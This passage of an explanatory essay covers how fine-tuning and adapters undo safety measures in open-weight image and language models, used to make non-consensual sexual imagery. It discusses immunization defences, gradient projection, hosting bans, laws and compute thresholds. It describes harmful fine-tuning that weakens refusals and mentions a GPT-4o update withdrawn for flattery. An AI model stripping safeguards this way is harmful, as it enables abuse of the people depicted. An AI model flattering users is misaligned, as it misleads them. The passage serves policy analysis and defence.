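This result is promising, but the test was small. The researchers used only 40 sexual images, all from one dataset, and divided them between building the defence and attacking it. An attacker with more varied images might do better, and outside testers have broken similar defences. The method also blocks one subject at a time, needs a good set of examples of that subject, and may reduce image quality for safe subjects that look similar.

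That last requirement rules out using the method to protect people's likenesses, since nobody can collect pictures of every possible victim. The method would instead have to block sexual content in general, even for people with a legitimate use for it. It also does nothing about the unprotected copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that people already have.

Researchers have made some progress with language models too. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) added a similar defence to a 7-billion-parameter model after unlearning had removed some of its biology knowledge. After retraining on 60 examples, the model's accuracy on four-choice questions rose to 63% without the defence but only 36% with it, where guessing would score about 25%. This attack was far smaller than the one in O'Brien and colleagues' study, which used 24,453 documents.

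### What a hosted service can check

A company that trains adapters on its own machines can check who the customer is, look at the training examples and refuse the job. If it accepts, it can test the finished model before letting anyone use it, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. A developer can include a safety filter with a downloadable model, but the user can switch it off.

Inspecting the examples is difficult. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *SafeGrad* that a few malicious examples in a customer's data can weaken a language model's refusals, and that existing defences get much worse as the share of such examples rises. Customers can also disguise what they are teaching the model, and Casper and colleagues list reliable detection as an unsolved problem.

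Yi and colleagues' solution is to change the training itself. The service computes a gradient g for the customer's task and a gradient s for staying safe. If the two point in conflicting directions, so that g · s is negative, it replaces g with

g − (g · s / s · s) s

which removes the part of g that works against s. With g = (3, −1) and s = (0, 2), for example, g · s is −2 and s · s is 4, so g becomes (3, 0). The model still learns the customer's task, but the update no longer directly undoes its safety training. Anyone training at home could leave this step out.

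Hosting can also be a trial before an open release. Both Casper's and Kamachee's teams recommend releasing models in stages, beginning with access through a website and then a fine-tuning service. The developer can see what people try to build and fix problems while it still has control. Hosting takes money and staff, so it is harder for universities and small companies.

### Civitai's ban and the copies

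Websites can make harmful adapters harder to find even if they can't stop people from training them. Civitai cited new legislation and pressure from payment processors when it banned models of real people in May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

Payment companies put direct pressure on sites. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that Civitai lost its card processor and paused card payments from 23 May, so users could no longer buy the site's currency or start a membership by card. Tensor.Art, a similar site, soon announced restrictions. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that these covered pornography in general as well as celebrities, and that the site called them temporary. Payment companies can evidently change a site's rules within weeks, but they are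 less suited to deciding which content is abusive. The Tensor.Art restrictions would also have affected people making lawful images.

Users had begun saving Civitai's models before the ban took effect. The site gave uploaders a short time before it deleted their models, and hundreds of people joined a group to copy them elsewhere. 404 Media found more than 5,000 copies on Hugging Face, at most about a tenth of what Civitai had deleted. The share that survived must be higher, because the group was still working and other copies were surely on other sites and private computers. Even so, someone looking for a model of a particular person could no longer simply search the most popular site.

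Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. Its ban on non-consensual sexual content didn't clearly cover a model of a real person that could also make ordinary pictures. Most of the copied models depicted female celebrities, but two depicted Vladimir Putin, which someone might want for satire.

Other models broke the rules openly. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, also from July 2025, describes a sexual model of an actress who looked like a teenager that had been on the site for almost five months. A Hugging Face spokeswoman said the company was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it. After Transformer sent a list of links, Hugging Face removed some of the models but not all.

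A few accounts seemed to have uploaded much of the sexual celebrity collection, and Hugging Face hadn't banned those that Transformer identified. Closing a few accounts is far easier than judging thousands of files one by one, so the company could probably have done more with little effort.

### The senator's letter

A year later, the AI Forensics audit of image-editing demos brought Hugging Face more official attention. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, a police service for reporting illegal content.

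In the United States, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive on 30 July 2026 as the ranking member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). She asked how the company reviewed tools before they became public, how many it had identified as able to make non-consensual intimate imagery, how many it had removed, and how a victim could report a tool. She asked for answers by 20 August but didn't order the company to change anything.

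In the letter, Hassan also asked whether Hugging Face had tried to filter prompts or scan results across its whole site. The letter cited the company's earlier comments to the press, in which it had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers used but said that neither measure was technically possible.

Her questions are mainly about tools that people run through Hugging Face's website, where somebody can in principle check each request. Filtering wouldn't affect an adapter that people download and run at home, so the site can only decide whether to host it.

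### Whom the laws cover

Most laws on non-consensual intimate imagery apply to the image and the person who publishes it, so they may not cover someone who makes an adapter but never publishes an image. Transformer noted in July 2025 that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had explicitly banned distributing tools for making this imagery.

| Law or proposal | Maker of an adapter | Host of an adapter | Person who makes or shares an image |
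|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, 2025 | Not for making the adapter | Must remove reported images, but not model files | Publishing is a crime |
| Arkansas Act 827, 2025 | Possibly, as a developer | Possibly, as a provider | Not covered by the provision on developers and providers |
| UK Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in 2025: tools for child sexual abuse images | Yes, and possession is also an offence | Possibly, as a supplier | Other offences apply |
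| UK intimate-image offences | No | Not for the adapter | Sharing is a crime, and a 2025 Act added an offence of creating |
| EU directive on violence against women, 2024 | No | Not for the adapter | Countries must criminalise making such images public |

In the United States, the Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person, including realistic fakes, without that person's consent. Websites covered by the Act must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. If an adapter's page shows a sexual sample image of a real person, the victim may be able to have the image removed, but the adapter can stay online.

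Arkansas went further in April 2025 with a provision, quoted by Kamachee and colleagues, that lets the state's attorney general sue a provider or developer of image-generation technology used to make deepfakes if the technology lacked "reasonable safeguards". This could include the developer of the base model. It might also include a hobbyist who uploads a 25 MB adapter, depending on how courts read "developer".

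The United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Bill contained the clearest rule on adapters, though only for child sexual abuse material. As introduced in February 2025, it would criminalise making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything made or adapted to create such images. Its definition includes electronic information, so it would cover an adapter trained for that purpose. For images of adults, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added an offence of creating an intimate image without consent, even if it is never shared. In December 2025 the government said it would also ban making and supplying "nudify" tools, which digitally undress people in photographs.

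**European Union.** The 2024 directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing manipulated sexual images without consent when this is likely to cause serious harm. In July 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin described the EU as moving toward a ban on nudification apps.

Rules on nudify tools would cover an app that advertises undressing, but people who upload adapters might evade them by showing only ordinary portraits. A ban on every unauthorised likeness would avoid that problem, but it would also prohibit satirical ones.

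### Why computing thresholds miss adapters

Some AI rules depend on how much computing a training run uses. For each token, training every weight takes about six operations per parameter, and training an adapter takes about four. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the totals are

pretraining on 15 trillion tokens: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³

adapter run on 100 million tokens: 4 × 8 billion × 100 million = 3.2 × 10¹⁸

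The adapter run therefore uses one part in 225,000 of the original computing.

European Commission guidelines from July 2025 explain when someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on the legal duties of a model provider. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Here, a third is 2.4 × 10²³ operations, or 75,000 times the compute of the adapter run. To reach that threshold, someone would have to train the adapter on 7.5 trillion tokens, half as many as were used in pretraining. If they can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, which is still about 10,000 times the compute of the adapter run.

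Fine-tuning needs little computing mainly because it uses little data, not because of adapters. Full fine-tuning on the same 100 million tokens would take 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, 50% more than with adapters, and would also fall far below the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues' 305-million-token attacks trained every weight, yet used only about 1/1,800 of the computing needed to pretrain their small model.

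The Commission's test decides who has to meet a provider's duties, such as documenting a model, and isn't meant to catch abuse. It makes sense to spare someone who has adapted a model to write in their company's style. But regulators can't tell that person from someone making an abusive adapter by the amount of computing used, so a lower threshold would mainly burden legitimate users without identifying abusive ones.

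Computing thresholds work better for identifying the developers of base models, who are few and use a great deal of computing power. Regulators could ask these developers to test what others might turn their models into. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers test the worst that fine-tuning can produce before any open release, and says current safeguards typically fail against the full range of changes a user can make. Few developers report such tests. Kamachee and colleagues found none in the published reports for ten families of open-weight video generators.

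### Are partial barriers worth having?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that making these tools harder to find is worthwhile. Many of the people who make these images are teenagers, who may give up if the search takes real effort. The researchers compare this with film and music piracy, where one review found that removing links from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%, although determined users could still find copies.

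The comparison with film piracy supports the point that many people take whatever is easiest, but it has limits. People who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while someone who can't find an adapter may turn to a photo editor or an undressing app. A ban on adapters could then move the abuse elsewhere without reducing it much.

The main reply is that nobody can recall a released model. When testers found that an update to GPT-4o was too flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It couldn't have done the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say people download more than 3 million times a month. Abusers have no reason to switch to a safer new generator as long as an older, unprotected one is good enough.

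That advantage may fade as older models look dated. An adapter generally works only with the model family it was trained for, so people have to rebuild their collections for each new generation of base models. If the new models resist harmful adaptation, rebuilding becomes harder. A single capable competitor without safeguards would make this protection ineffective, and Kamachee and colleagues accept that powerful open-weight models are probably inevitable.

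Adapters also weaken some barriers more than others. A model's built-in resistance has to stop even the most skilled and patient person who wants to adapt it, because that person can share the finished adapter with everyone else, while a hosting ban only has to discourage people from downloading it. Resistance that lasts 2,500 steps may therefore prevent very little if one person gets past it and a popular site hosts the adapter, but it could help a good deal if the adapter is hard to find.

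These measures also burden different people. Pretraining filters may remove text that biology students need, and broad bans can exclude consensual adult work. Open weights also let independent researchers look for safety problems without asking a company's permission. Banning sexual models of real people who haven't agreed to them, and closing the accounts that keep uploading them, would affect legitimate users very little. It's harder to justify restricting open-weight models in general when the defences are this easy to undo and many abusers can already get what they want from a single photograph.
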